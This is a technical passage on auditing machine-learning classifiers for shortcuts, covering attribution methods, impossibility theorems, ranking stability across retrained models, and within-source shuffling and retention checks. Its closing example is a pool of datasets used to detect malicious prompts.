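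The attribution methods fail more clearly on the balanced networks. These networks had an AUC of about 0.89 on all three test sets, yet the watermark's area got about twice the average attribution. The networks may have used some of those pixels to correct for the watermark, as with the suppressors described earlier, but their attributions look much like those of a network that depends on the shortcut.

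Clark and colleagues say the cause is salience, meaning that bright or sharply outlined parts of a picture receive high attribution regardless of what the model has learned. They repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 1 was the darkest value and 0 the brightest. The pictures contained the same information and the networks did equally well, but the watermark now lowered the attribution in its area for Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP. It did the same for integrated gradients on the confounded and balanced networks. One would expect this from integrated gradients with a reference of zero, because reversing the scale puts bright pixels close to the reference.

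A second experiment varied the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. Training on data where brightness predicted the class reduced the AUC on balanced data from 0.97 to 0.64. Four of the five methods gave more credit to brightness in brighter pictures, regardless of training. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to changes in brightness only in networks that had learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network and left the methods at their default settings, so other combinations of network and settings might do better.

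The results don't overturn Lapuschkin and colleagues' discovery. Their classifier did use the tag, because editing the tag changed its predictions. What no longer holds is the common lesson that the heatmap alone revealed the shortcut. A tag in the corner might have lit up in a classifier that ignored it. (The deep network's map didn't highlight the tag, but the two models were of very different kinds, so the comparison doesn't isolate what they had learned.)

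Attribution was still useful for deciding what to edit. Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped the deep network's maps by similarity and found a cluster of aeroplane pictures whose maps highlighted the padding at the borders. They had missed this when inspecting maps by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, so this suspected shortcut was real too.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

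Clark and colleagues knew where the watermark was, but an auditor usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, always in only one class.

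They first checked that the models depended on the planted signal, using what they call a spurious score. To compute it, they took images that lacked the signal and that the model didn't assign to the associated class, added the signal to each, and measured the share that the model then assigned to that class. They counted models with a score above 0.85 as spurious and models with scores below 0.1 for every signal and class as normal.

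The researchers then compared each model's attributions on tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For the dog pictures, the four attribution methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on spurious models, but they also scored between 0.73 and 0.81 on normal models, which ignored the tag. With plain gradients, normal models scored higher than spurious ones, at 0.76 and 0.71. The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag, and none of the methods reliably exposed it even when the researchers knew it was there.

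Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw attribution maps, some the most influential training examples, and some scores from TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions.

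People who weren't warned about shortcuts gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without any. The explanations may have made them slightly more cautious, but none led to a clear rejection. Among people who were warned, only those given TCAV rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV can't detect unknown shortcuts, though, because the user has to name the concept first.

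When an auditor already suspects a shortcut, the paper recommends computing attributions on inputs that contain it, for the class that goes with it. Averaging over ordinary inputs, or over all classes, could easily hide the shortcut.

### Why one attribution may not be enough

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of these failures are unavoidable. Their main theorem applies to every attribution method with two properties, which marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients both have:

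- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the example and its average output on the reference set, Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem also assumes that the possible models are rich enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way near the example and follow straight lines further away. Ordinary neural networks can do this. The reference set must also include some values outside the region near the example.

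Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output is sensitive to small changes in one feature, and decides by any rule that uses only the attributions. Let the rule's sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models that are sensitive to the feature, that it answers "yes". Let its specificity be the lowest probability, over all models that aren't, that it answers "no". The theorem states that

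specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule of this kind can beat guessing across all the possible models.

A model with one feature shows why. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the reference. Let the example have the value 1 and the reference the value 0, and consider four models whose output at 0 is 0:

| How the output changes as the feature increases | Attribution | Sensitive near 1? |
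|---|---|---|
| It stays at 0 | 0 | no |
| It falls to −1 at 0.5, then climbs through 0 at 1 | 0 | yes |
| It rises to 1 at 0.5, then stays there | 1 | no |
| It climbs steadily through 1 at 1 | 1 | yes |

An attribution of 0 or 1 is compatible with both answers, and the same construction shows this for any other value. The construction also extends to models with many features by linearity, because one can let the output depend on this feature alone.

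This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and tested whether attributions could identify the features that mattered. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images, where each pixel counted as a feature.

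Auditors often want to know instead what would happen if the marker were removed altogether. A comparison with a reference comes closer to measuring this, and the theorem does not apply to a yes-or-no marker because it has no nearby values. But attributions can still cancel out when features interact. Suppose a marker and a cue each occur in half of the reference set, independently. The marker raises the model's output by 1 when the cue is present and lowers it by 3 when the cue is absent. For an item with both, the marker adds −0.5 if it comes first in the Shapley calculation and +0.5 if it comes second. These average to a Shapley value of 0, although removing the marker from this item would lower the output by 1.

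The theorem does not apply to linear models, because they behave the same way near an example as everywhere else. It also does not apply to gradients if the question is only about extremely small changes. The general solution is to query the model repeatedly with changed inputs and check whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues show that random queries can get as close to certainty as one likes, provided there is a limit on how steeply the output can change.

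The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features tested together. In their example, the output can't change faster than the input, and the auditor wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in the input can move the output by more than 1 per cent. By their formula, five queries give a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting this for a single feature. Testing ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes about 20,000 queries. An auditor who already knows what the marker looks like can use far fewer queries by adding or removing it.

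### Comparing attributions between models

If salient features get credit in every model, one can compare that credit across models instead of reading a single map. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a direct reply to Adebayo and colleagues. They object that the similarity scores have no meaningful baseline. In their simulation of a user who sees only images without the shortcut, a perfect explanation scored 0.991 and random noise scored 0.996.

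They instead trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without one. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using the attribution maps of 70 models from each group, and tested it on the remaining 30 from each. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time on one set of simple shapes and 99 to 100 per cent on another (guessing would give 50 per cent on both). On the second set, it succeeded even with maps for images that didn't contain the shortcut and came from unrelated classes, although a person could see nothing unusual in those maps.

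So attribution maps do contain information about shortcuts, even if people can't read it. But the classifier learned from 140 models in which the researchers had planted the shortcut, and it would probably be of little use for a completely different kind of shortcut.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method for finding out whether a classifier relies on an attribute such as a patient's sex. It needs only three models. The test model is the classifier being audited. The balanced model learns the same task from data in which the attribute doesn't predict the label, and the attribute predictor learns to recognise the attribute. All three models are given the same test images.

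For each model, the procedure divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution and takes each region's median rank over the test set. It then asks whether the test model and the attribute predictor rank the regions similarly in ways that the balanced model doesn't explain. If r stands for the correlation between two rankings, and T, A and B for the test model, attribute predictor and balanced model, this partial correlation is

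(r_TA − r_TB r_AB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)].

Achara and colleagues planted strong associations between hair colour and gender in pictures of faces, between fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and between Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. For faces and X-rays, the training data had 4,975 examples of each common combination and 25 of each rare one. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays, and 0.89 for brain scans.

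The researchers then increased the share of rare combinations to as much as 40 per cent of the training data. The partial correlation fell to around zero for X-rays and became negative for faces, while accuracy in the worst-served group rose. A linear probe on the test model's activations would not have detected the change. For faces, one network's probe predicted gender with an AUC of 0.98 when the shortcut was strongest and 0.97 when the data were balanced, even though the network relied on gender much less with balanced data.

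OSCAR also produces a map of the regions that contribute most to the correlation. When Achara and colleagues reduced the weight of these regions inside one of the face networks, accuracy in the worst group rose from 21 to 75 per cent. With shuffled versions of the map, accuracy stayed at 21 per cent on average. The method hardly helped with X-rays, perhaps because the cues to a patient's sex are spread over the whole image. It raised worst-group accuracy from 26 to 30 per cent in one network and lowered it slightly in the other.

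The partial correlation doesn't remove salience completely. If all three rankings correlate at 0.8 only because the same sharp edges rank high in each, the formula still gives (0.8 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64) = 0.44. A moderately high value is therefore weak evidence by itself, and it makes sense to also train a second balanced model and run it through the procedure as if it were the test model. The reported significance tests don't replace this comparison, since they only check whether the rankings of regions agree more than random orderings would.

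The method also requires the images to be roughly aligned, so that a region means the same thing in each, and the attributions to be reasonably good to begin with. Results apply to the whole dataset and can miss a shortcut that affects a small subset. For a pooled dataset, the attribute would be the source, and the balanced model would need positives and negatives from every source, which many pools can't provide. Alignment is less of a problem with tabular or sparse-autoencoder features, because each feature has the same meaning in every example.

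Another approach compares examples within one model. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, divide each prediction of a classifier that uses images and text into contributions from the image, the text and their interaction, and flag predictions with an unusual division. They planted a hospital marker in 6 per cent of a set of X-ray studies, and the method separated the affected predictions perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. But they acknowledge that the method would miss a common shortcut, because the affected predictions would not be unusual. In the four-source example, half of all items have the marker S, so they wouldn't stand out.

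### Planting a marker in one's own pool

Published tests are a poor guide to how a method will do on a different detector, but running one's own is fairly simple:

1. Choose a marker that resembles the suspected shortcuts, such as a fixed opening phrase or a pattern of line breaks for text. If possible, test an inconspicuous marker as well as an obvious one.
2. Make three copies of the training data. In the informative copy, put the marker on 95 per cent of the positives and 5 per cent of the negatives. In the uninformative copy, put it on half of each. Leave the third copy unmarked. Use the same percentages in every source.
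3. Train five models on each copy with different random seeds.
4. Measure Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score for every model. It should be above 0.85 for the informative copy and below 0.1 for the others. If it isn't, change the marker or the percentages, because the attributions would have no clear right answer.
5. Add the marker to a fixed set of test items and compute the attributions for all 15 models, with the same method, reference set and grouping of features as in the real audit.

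The pass criterion should have two parts. First, the marker's average attribution should be higher in every model trained on the informative copy than in any model trained on the other two. In a comparison with only the five uninformative models, this would happen by chance once in 252 times. Second, the marker should rank at or near the top in the informative models and, in the others, below the features that the auditor would investigate. The methods that Clark and colleagues tested would fail the first part, because the watermark's attribution was highest in the networks trained without watermarks, and they would probably fail the second as well.

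It is important to fix any cut-off before seeing the results. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, planted a spike at the start of every positive training example in 24 datasets. Their score is the largest average gradient at any time point, as a share of the total. With a cut-off of 0.15, this method detected the shortcut in 19 of the 24 datasets and raised no false alarms on the original data. But one of the original datasets scored 0.146, so a slightly lower cut-off would have produced a false alarm.

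With enough computing power, one can also vary the marker's frequency in steps and check that its attribution rises with the model's dependence on it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants coloured blocks in anywhere from none to all of the training images, but tracks the attribution of the real content instead. This attribution fell along with accuracy on clean images as the models came to rely on the blocks, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets.

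Tests on language models need one more control, because inserting a marker into a text can change the output for other reasons. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) studies whether models cite a passage because of a planted piece of text. It measures the citation rate with and without the planted text in the same context, then subtracts the second rate from the first to exclude citations the model would have made anyway.

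In the four-source example, let P be a planted marker, assigned at random among items with the same source and label. S and G keep their weights of 3.47 and 1.69, and their average attributions of 1.73 and 0.85. The results for P depend on how often it occurs:

| Share of positives with P | Share of negatives with P | Weight of P | Average attribution of P | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
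| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 per cent | 20 per cent | 2.77 | 1.39 | 0.43 |
| 95 per cent | 5 per cent | 5.89 | 2.94 | 1 |

At 80 and 20 per cent, the percentages Clark and colleagues used, P changes fewer than half of the relevant decisions because S often outweighs it. At 95 and 5 per cent, P determines every decision and ranks first. When P is uninformative, it receives no credit. Marginal Shapley values therefore pass the test here, as they should for a linear model.

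They can still fail if the marker consists of several features, because ten identical copies of P could each rank below G, just as the copies of S did. With the planted test, the auditor would find this problem before relying on the ranking.

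## Measuring how far the ranking moves by chance

An attribution method that passes the planted test can still give a different ranking the next time someone runs the audit. Chance enters in three places, and each needs its own measurement:

| What varies | What stays fixed | How to measure it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling inside the attribution method | Model and data | Rerun the method with new seeds and new reference sets | More samples |
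| The training seed | Data and attribution settings | Retrain, then recompute the ranking | Averaging over models |
| The sources in the pool | Training and attribution settings | Draw whole sources, retrain, recompute | More sources |

An interval next to a feature's rank means little unless the auditor states which of these varied.

### Noise in the attribution

Because SHAP software samples both the feature sets and the reference examples, a rerun can give different values for the same model. In the four-source example, suppose the reference set is 100 items drawn at random from the pool. The attribution of S for any one item then has a standard error of 0.17. Drawing 25 items from each source removes this noise, because exactly half of the reference items then carry the marker.

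Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the first two kinds of variation separately. They kept the trained model fixed and changed the reference sample of 100 examples five times, then kept the explainer's settings fixed and changed the training seed. Retraining generally moved the explanations more on two small datasets, with fewer than 1,000 records each, while changing the reference sample moved them more on two datasets of about 45,000 records. For one neural network trained on loan records, two runs on the same model and the same applicant disagreed about the top feature 42.9 per cent of the time. The attributions had hardly changed, but several features had similar attributions, so small changes reordered them. Measuring changes in rank is therefore better than measuring changes in attribution values.

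These were explanations of single predictions. Averaging over many examples removes much of the noise, and retraining the model may then matter far more than rerunning the explainer. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) compared the two for average attributions on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. A pair counted as unstable if its order reversed in more than 10 per cent of runs. Rerunning the explainer on one neural network made 11 per cent of the pairs unstable, or 4 per cent with a larger reference sample. Retraining the network made 87 per cent unstable.

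*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides an efficient check for estimation noise alone. The procedure tests whether the top feature really scores higher than all the others, then whether the second really scores higher than those below it, and so on until a test fails. If four tests succeed before the first failure, the first four ranks are correct with, say, 95 per cent confidence. Another version keeps sampling until it has verified as many ranks as the user wants. Both versions verify the ranking for only one trained model.

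### Equally good models that disagree

Many models can fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call these models together a Rashomon set. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024) defines the set as all models whose loss is less than 1 + ε times the lowest possible loss, for some small tolerance ε.

Identical copies of S are a simple case, because they can share its weight in any way without changing a prediction. Suppose there is one copy, S′, and training puts all the weight on either S or S′, depending on the random seed. With some seeds, the ranking is S, G, S′, with average attributions of 1.73, 0.85 and 0. With the others, S and S′ swap places. The models make the same predictions in both cases, so they are equally accurate on any test.

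The choice is rarely this stark in real models, but gradient boosting, a popular method, comes close. It builds a model from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, describes how one of two nearly interchangeable features gains a lead. The first tree picks one almost arbitrarily, and the remaining errors make later trees slightly more likely to pick it too, so its lead grows.

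A bigger model makes the rankings less reproducible. At a correlation of 0.9, a single model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible rankings of all the methods tested, scoring 0.938 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Averages over separately trained models scored about 0.98. The difference was much larger on the breast-cancer data, where the usual single model scored 0.376 and the average scored 0.925.

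The best single model can rank features differently from models that perform almost as well. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the feature ranking from the best small decision tree with the ranking from 10,000 near-best trees, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. On the "bank" dataset, tau was −0.22 for the best tree and 0.64 when the best 100 trees were used instead.

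### Why no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues prove that this problem has no complete solution. They consider three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that model gives the first a higher attribution.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it places one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

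The theorem assumes that for some pair of features there are two models, f and f′, where the first feature has the higher attribution in f and the second has the higher attribution in f′. A complete ranking must rank one of the two higher, say the first. A stable ranking is the same for both models, so it also ranks the first feature higher for f′. But a ranking faithful to f′ must rank the second feature higher, which is a contradiction.

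For S and S′, an auditor can report either the order found in one model, which may reverse after retraining, or a tie.

Caraker and colleagues also checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Writing the formal version, which contains 305 theorems and lemmas, exposed two contradictions in their original assumptions. The main theorem assumes only that opposing models exist. They do if the two features play the same role in the data and the training procedure is random and favours neither, but correlation alone isn't enough. In a set of loan records, a person's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, and their order never changed.

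The paper's numerical bounds need stronger assumptions. For gradient boosting, they predict that the first feature chosen from a group with correlation ρ gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the others. This assumes that

- all features within a group are equally correlated, and separate groups are independent
- a feature's attribution is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it
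- each split captures all of the signal that the feature offers.

At ρ = 0.9 the formula gives a ratio of 5.3, but simulations that counted splits gave 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. Caraker and colleagues describe the bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions, which seems right.

They also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 gradient-boosted models on each with different seeds. In 52 of them, or 68 per cent, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10 per cent of the models. Among datasets with 20 or more features, the share was 93 per cent. The survey counted any correlated pair, including pairs near the bottom of the ranking, although the paper's introduction describes the result as the "most important feature" changing.

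They call 68 per cent a lower bound, because with 20 models they would often miss a pair that is only slightly unstable. They could also make the opposite error, since a pair that truly reverses 5 per cent of the time has a 7.5 per cent chance of crossing their limit by luck. If there were 20 such pairs and they were independent, the chance of at least one crossing it would be 79 per cent.

Pools are especially prone to this problem because markers left by the same template are almost perfectly correlated and about equally useful. Having few sources makes it worse. A yes-or-no feature that is constant within each of four sources can split the sources into two groups in only seven ways, so among any eight such features, at least two must match exactly or be exact opposites, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

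### Averaging over models and testing pairs

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train about 25 models with different seeds and average their attributions. The deployed model doesn't change. To decide which differences to trust, they compute for each pair of features

Z = |average difference| / (s / √M),

where M is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two attributions across models. If Z is below 1.96, they report a tie.

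Resampling the data used for the explanation cannot replace retraining. In a simulation with correlated features, resampling left the share of reversals at 16 to 19 per cent, the same as for a single model, while averaging over 25 models reduced it to between 3 and 4 per cent.

Some pairs of features need many more models before their order is stable. The most unstable pair in the breast-cancer data, two measures of tumour size, still reversed 30 per cent of the time when averaged over 25 models. By the paper's formula, it would take about 120 models to reduce this to 5 per cent. The published figure of zero reversals at 50 models isn't evidence against that estimate, because the experiment had only 50 models and so only one possible average of 50.

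The paper also states that a pair with Z above 1.96 reverses at most about 2.5 per cent of the time. This is roughly true of the average over the models, but not of a single retrained model. The paper's own formula for a single model is Φ(−Z/√M), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and M is the number of models. With Z = 1.96 and M = 25, it gives 35 per cent. An auditor can therefore have good evidence that one feature ranks higher on average and still see the opposite order in the next model.

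A tie means only that the two features couldn't be told apart using these models, and with five models many real differences will look like ties. Averaging can also create misleading ties. Suppose all the weight falls on S in 13 of 25 seeds and on S′ in the other 12. The averages are then 0.90 for S, 0.83 for S′ and 0.85 for G, and Z is far below 1.96 for every pair. The genuine cue, G, appears tied with two markers that jointly determine every decision. If the auditor groups the markers, as with other features that share credit, the group gets 1.73 in every model and G gets 0.85.

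### Reporting ranks with intervals

Testing every pair at a threshold of 1.96 produces false differences when there are many features. If all 30 features in a dataset were truly tied, about 22 of the 435 pairs would appear to differ. Pairwise ties can also be awkward to report, because feature A may tie with B and B with C while A ranks above C.

The most suitable method for this audit is probably the one that Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) introduce in *Confident Feature Ranking*. It gives each feature a range of possible ranks, it allows ties and correlated attributions, and it needs only a table of attributions. To measure variation from retraining, it works as follows:

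1. Make a table with one row per trained model and one column per feature or group. Each entry is the average attribution in that model.
2. For each pair of columns, run a paired t-test in both directions. This tests whether the average difference between the columns is larger than chance would explain.
3. Correct for the number of tests with Holm's procedure. With m tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails.
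4. A feature's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of features significantly above it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number significantly below it.

With 95 per cent confidence, all the intervals contain the true ranks at once, so an auditor can choose which features to discuss after seeing the results. The candidates for the top five are all the features whose best possible rank is five or better. In the example with S and S′, all three features get the interval 1 to 3. When the markers are grouped, the group gets rank 1 and G gets rank 2.

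The method is conservative. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, intervals designed to be right 90 per cent of the time were almost always right, so they were wider than necessary. With 30 features and 25 models, the first difference tested has to exceed about 4.6 standard errors to count as significant. Leaving out features with almost no attribution reduces the number of tests, but the auditor should choose the cut-off beforehand.

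A simpler approach is to resample the rows many times, rank the features each time and report the middle 95 per cent of each feature's ranks. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) explains that such intervals are too narrow when values are tied or nearly tied, which is when an auditor needs them. The R package *csranks* (2024) implements some sound alternatives that also start from differences between pairs.

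### Four sources are four observations

Each row of the table can also be a single item, with one model's local attributions as entries. Neuhof and Benjamini mainly use their method this way, but it requires independent rows. Items in a pool aren't independent draws from all possible sources, because items from the same source share its template, collection method and proportion of positives.

Treating the items as independent makes the results look far too certain. Resampling the 4,000 items of the four-source example and refitting the logistic regression gives the weight of S a standard error of about 0.10 and an interval from 3.28 to 3.66. The weight is 36 standard errors from zero, but the interval applies only to new items from the same mixture of sources.

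To see how the ranking might change with other sources, one has to resample whole sources. This means drawing four sources with replacement, pooling them, retraining the model and recomputing the ranking. Averaging one model's attributions by source isn't enough, since S averages 1.73 in all four. The chance of drawing only from A and B is (1/2)⁴, or one in sixteen, and the chance of drawing only from C and D is the same. In these draws, one in eight overall, S is present on every item or on none, so its weight can't be estimated. In the other draws, the weight ranges from 2.77, when B is the only marked source and D the only unmarked one, to 4.39, when A is the only marked source and C the only unmarked one.

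A 95 per cent interval for the weight of S can't leave out an eighth of the draws, so this procedure gives no usable interval. This fairly reflects the evidence, because the 4,000 items provide only four observations of how sources differ, two with the marker and two without.

Counting the possible placements leads to the same conclusion. A marker can be placed on two of four sources in six ways, and two of those separate the mostly positive sources from the mostly negative ones. A meaningless marker would therefore line up with the label this well one time in three. If half the sources are mostly positive, the chance falls to one in ten with six sources and one in 35 with eight. Collecting another thousand items from source A would not change these chances.

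The auditor should therefore report the number of sources next to any interval. With only a handful of sources, showing the result for each possible change of sources is more informative than computing an interval. The retention measure is based on removing one source at a time, which has the advantage that S can still be estimated in all four cases here.

### Stable rankings can still be wrong

A method can easily make rankings agree between runs without improving them. Hwang and colleagues tested a common simplification that replaces the reference examples with a few cluster averages, and found that explanations varied much less from run to run. On the loan records, however, 78 to 90 per cent of these explanations had a top three that differed substantially from the top three obtained with the full training data as the reference. For a decision tree, the figure was 89 per cent with cluster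 averages and 6 per cent with ordinary random samples.

A ranking can be stable and correct about the model but still mislead about the property. The logistic regression fitted to S and G has a single best solution, so every training seed gives the same weights and S always ranks first. The rank interval for S from retraining would contain only rank 1, however many models the auditor trained, even though S is useless within any single source.

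## Comparing feature importance within and across sources

Retraining can't expose a shortcut like S, but an auditor can find it by shuffling each feature only among items from the same source. The auditor can also refit the model with one source left out at a time and measure how much of the feature's weight remains. This second check also works on pools with many one-class sources, but it doesn't detect S.

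### Shuffling within a source

Ordinary permutation importance shuffles a feature's values across the whole pool, which breaks the feature's link with both the label and the source. The drop in performance therefore combines what the feature adds within each source with what it adds by revealing the source. Shuffling values only within each source preserves that source's mix of values, so the model loses only what the feature adds within sources.

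König, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Feature Importance*, introduced the general method. It measures a feature's importance relative to any chosen set of variables, including variables that weren't available when the model was trained. An item's source is usually such a variable. In the notation of Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a paper about an R package that computes this measure, the importance of feature j is

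E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

L is the loss, X₋ⱼ stands for the other features, and X̃ⱼ is a replacement for feature j drawn from items that agree on the chosen variables. Choosing no variables gives ordinary permutation importance, and choosing all the other features gives what the literature calls conditional feature importance. Drawing the replacements can require a statistical model of the features, but when the only chosen variable is the source, a simple shuffle is enough:

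1. Keep the sources that have both positives and negatives, and compute the AUC in each.
2. Shuffle the feature, or the group of features, among the items of each source.
3. Compute the AUCs again and average the drop over the sources. Repeat the shuffle several times, because a single one is noisy.

In the four-source example, the results depend on both where one shuffles and where one measures:

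| Shuffle | Drop in | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the pool | pooled AUC | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Across the pool | within-source AUC | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Within sources | pooled AUC | 0 | 0.05 |
| Within sources | within-source AUC | 0 | 0.20 |

The last row gives the correct within-source importances. S scores 0 because it is constant in every source, so shuffling it there changes nothing. Shuffling G lowers the within-source AUC from 0.70 to 0.50, which is chance. The second row is misleading because it shuffles S across the whole pool. This scatters the marker at random inside each source, where the model's large weight on it obscures much of the signal from G. S then appears to matter within sources, even though it is constant in each one in the original data.

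Holding all the other features fixed as well as the source can miss redundant features. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) points this out, and *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives a similar warning. Two strongly dependent features can each be important on their own and still both get a very low conditional score, because each contains the other's information, so a genuine cue with a near-duplicate would look useless.

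According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), a nonzero conditional score shows that a feature has information about the label that the other features lack. A nonzero relative score, which is computed with only the source fixed, doesn't guarantee this when features depend on one another, because shuffling still separates a feature from those it normally occurs with. A suppressor that varies within a source, such as a channel that records only the heartbeat, can therefore score high without predicting the label by itself.

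The check also can't detect artefacts that arise inside a source. In Voznyuk and Grabovoy's arXiv sets, human and machine abstracts from the same set differ in their line breaks, so line breaks would get a high within-source score. A score of 0 doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut, either. The empty corner of the X-ray, which only corrects for the scanner, is constant within each hospital and would score 0, as S does. Finally, the check needs sources that contain both classes, which rules out most of the data in many pools.

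### How much of its weight a feature keeps

Shuffling examines one fitted model. The second check asks whether the training procedure would still have relied on the feature if one of the sources had been missing. Fomin calls the measure retention. If wⱼ is the feature's weight in a linear model trained on the full pool, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when source i is left out, then

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ.

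A value near 1 means that no single source accounts for the weight. A value near 0 means that removing some source nearly eliminates the weight, and a negative value means that removing one reverses its sign. Fomin limits the ratio to between 0 and 2 and ignores features whose full weight is practically zero.

The four-source example gives these weights:

| Source left out | Weight of S | Weight of G |
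|---|---|---|
| None | 3.47 | 1.69 |
| A | 3.12 | 1.69 |
| B | 3.93 | 1.69 |
| C | 3.12 | 1.69 |
| D | 3.93 | 1.69 |

The retention of G is 1.00 and that of S is 3.12/3.47 = 0.90. S passes easily because, as in leave-one-source-out evaluation, a model trained without A still learns from source B that S means "positive". By contrast, a marker found only in A gets a positive weight on the full pool because A has a higher share of positives than B. Without A, no training item has the marker, so a model with any penalty on large weights gives it a weight of 0, and its retention is 0.

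Retention therefore finds markers that belong to one source but misses those that several sources share. Leaving out groups of sources helps find shared markers. Without A and B, no training item has S, so its retention drops to 0 while that of G stays at 1. But finding a marker shared by three sources means leaving out all three, and trying every combination soon requires a lot of computation. With 17 sources, there are 136 pairs and 680 triples. It is more practical to group sources that share a template or pipeline, as for the held-out tests.

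A genuine cue can also have low retention. Suppose the data include two more measurements of G, which agree with it in B, C and D but are noise in A. On the full pool, the model puts most of the weight on G, because G is reliable everywhere. Without A, the three measurements are identical, and a weak ridge penalty divides the weight equally among them. G's retention is therefore only about a third, although the model uses the cue as much as before. Computing retention from the total weight on all three measurements avoids this.

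### Retention in a pool of prompts

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, developed retention for classifiers that separate malicious from benign prompts. The pool has 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47 per cent of them malicious. For the held-out tests, Fomin merged two datasets that use the same system prompt, which left 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones.

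The main classifier was a logistic regression on the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 with whole datasets held out. With three other language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

The AUC of 0.912 comes from pooling the scores of 17 different models, which can distort it, so results for single datasets are better evidence. For the six datasets with official test splits, accuracy on the split, with the rest of the dataset in training, was 1.2 to 25.4 points higher than when Fomin held the dataset out. Some of this difference probably comes from using a threshold of 0.5 throughout, when the best value ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. There is a smaller bias in the other direction because the held-out datasets weren't completely new to the classifier. An audit for duplicates found that 10.5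 per cent were exact copies across datasets, all of them benign.

A source classifier trained on sparse-autoencoder features identified the correct dataset 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent by chance. Fomin then trained a malicious-prompt classifier on the same features and computed retention for the 50 features with the largest weights. Retention was below 0.5 for 14 of the 50 (28 per cent). With a second language model, Gemma-3-27B, the share was 44 per cent.

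These shares depend heavily on the threshold. For Llama, a threshold of 0.3 flags 14 per cent of the top 50 and one of 0.7 flags 56 per cent. Part of the problem is that retention is a minimum, so it falls as the number of sources grows. Fomin reports that weights varied by about 16 per cent on average between versions that left out different datasets. If this variation were roughly normal, the lowest of 18 values would typically be 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, giving a retention of about 0.7 for a feature of ordinary stability. With four sources, the same variation would give about 0.84. A threshold that suits one pool may therefore be wrong for a pool with a different number of sources.

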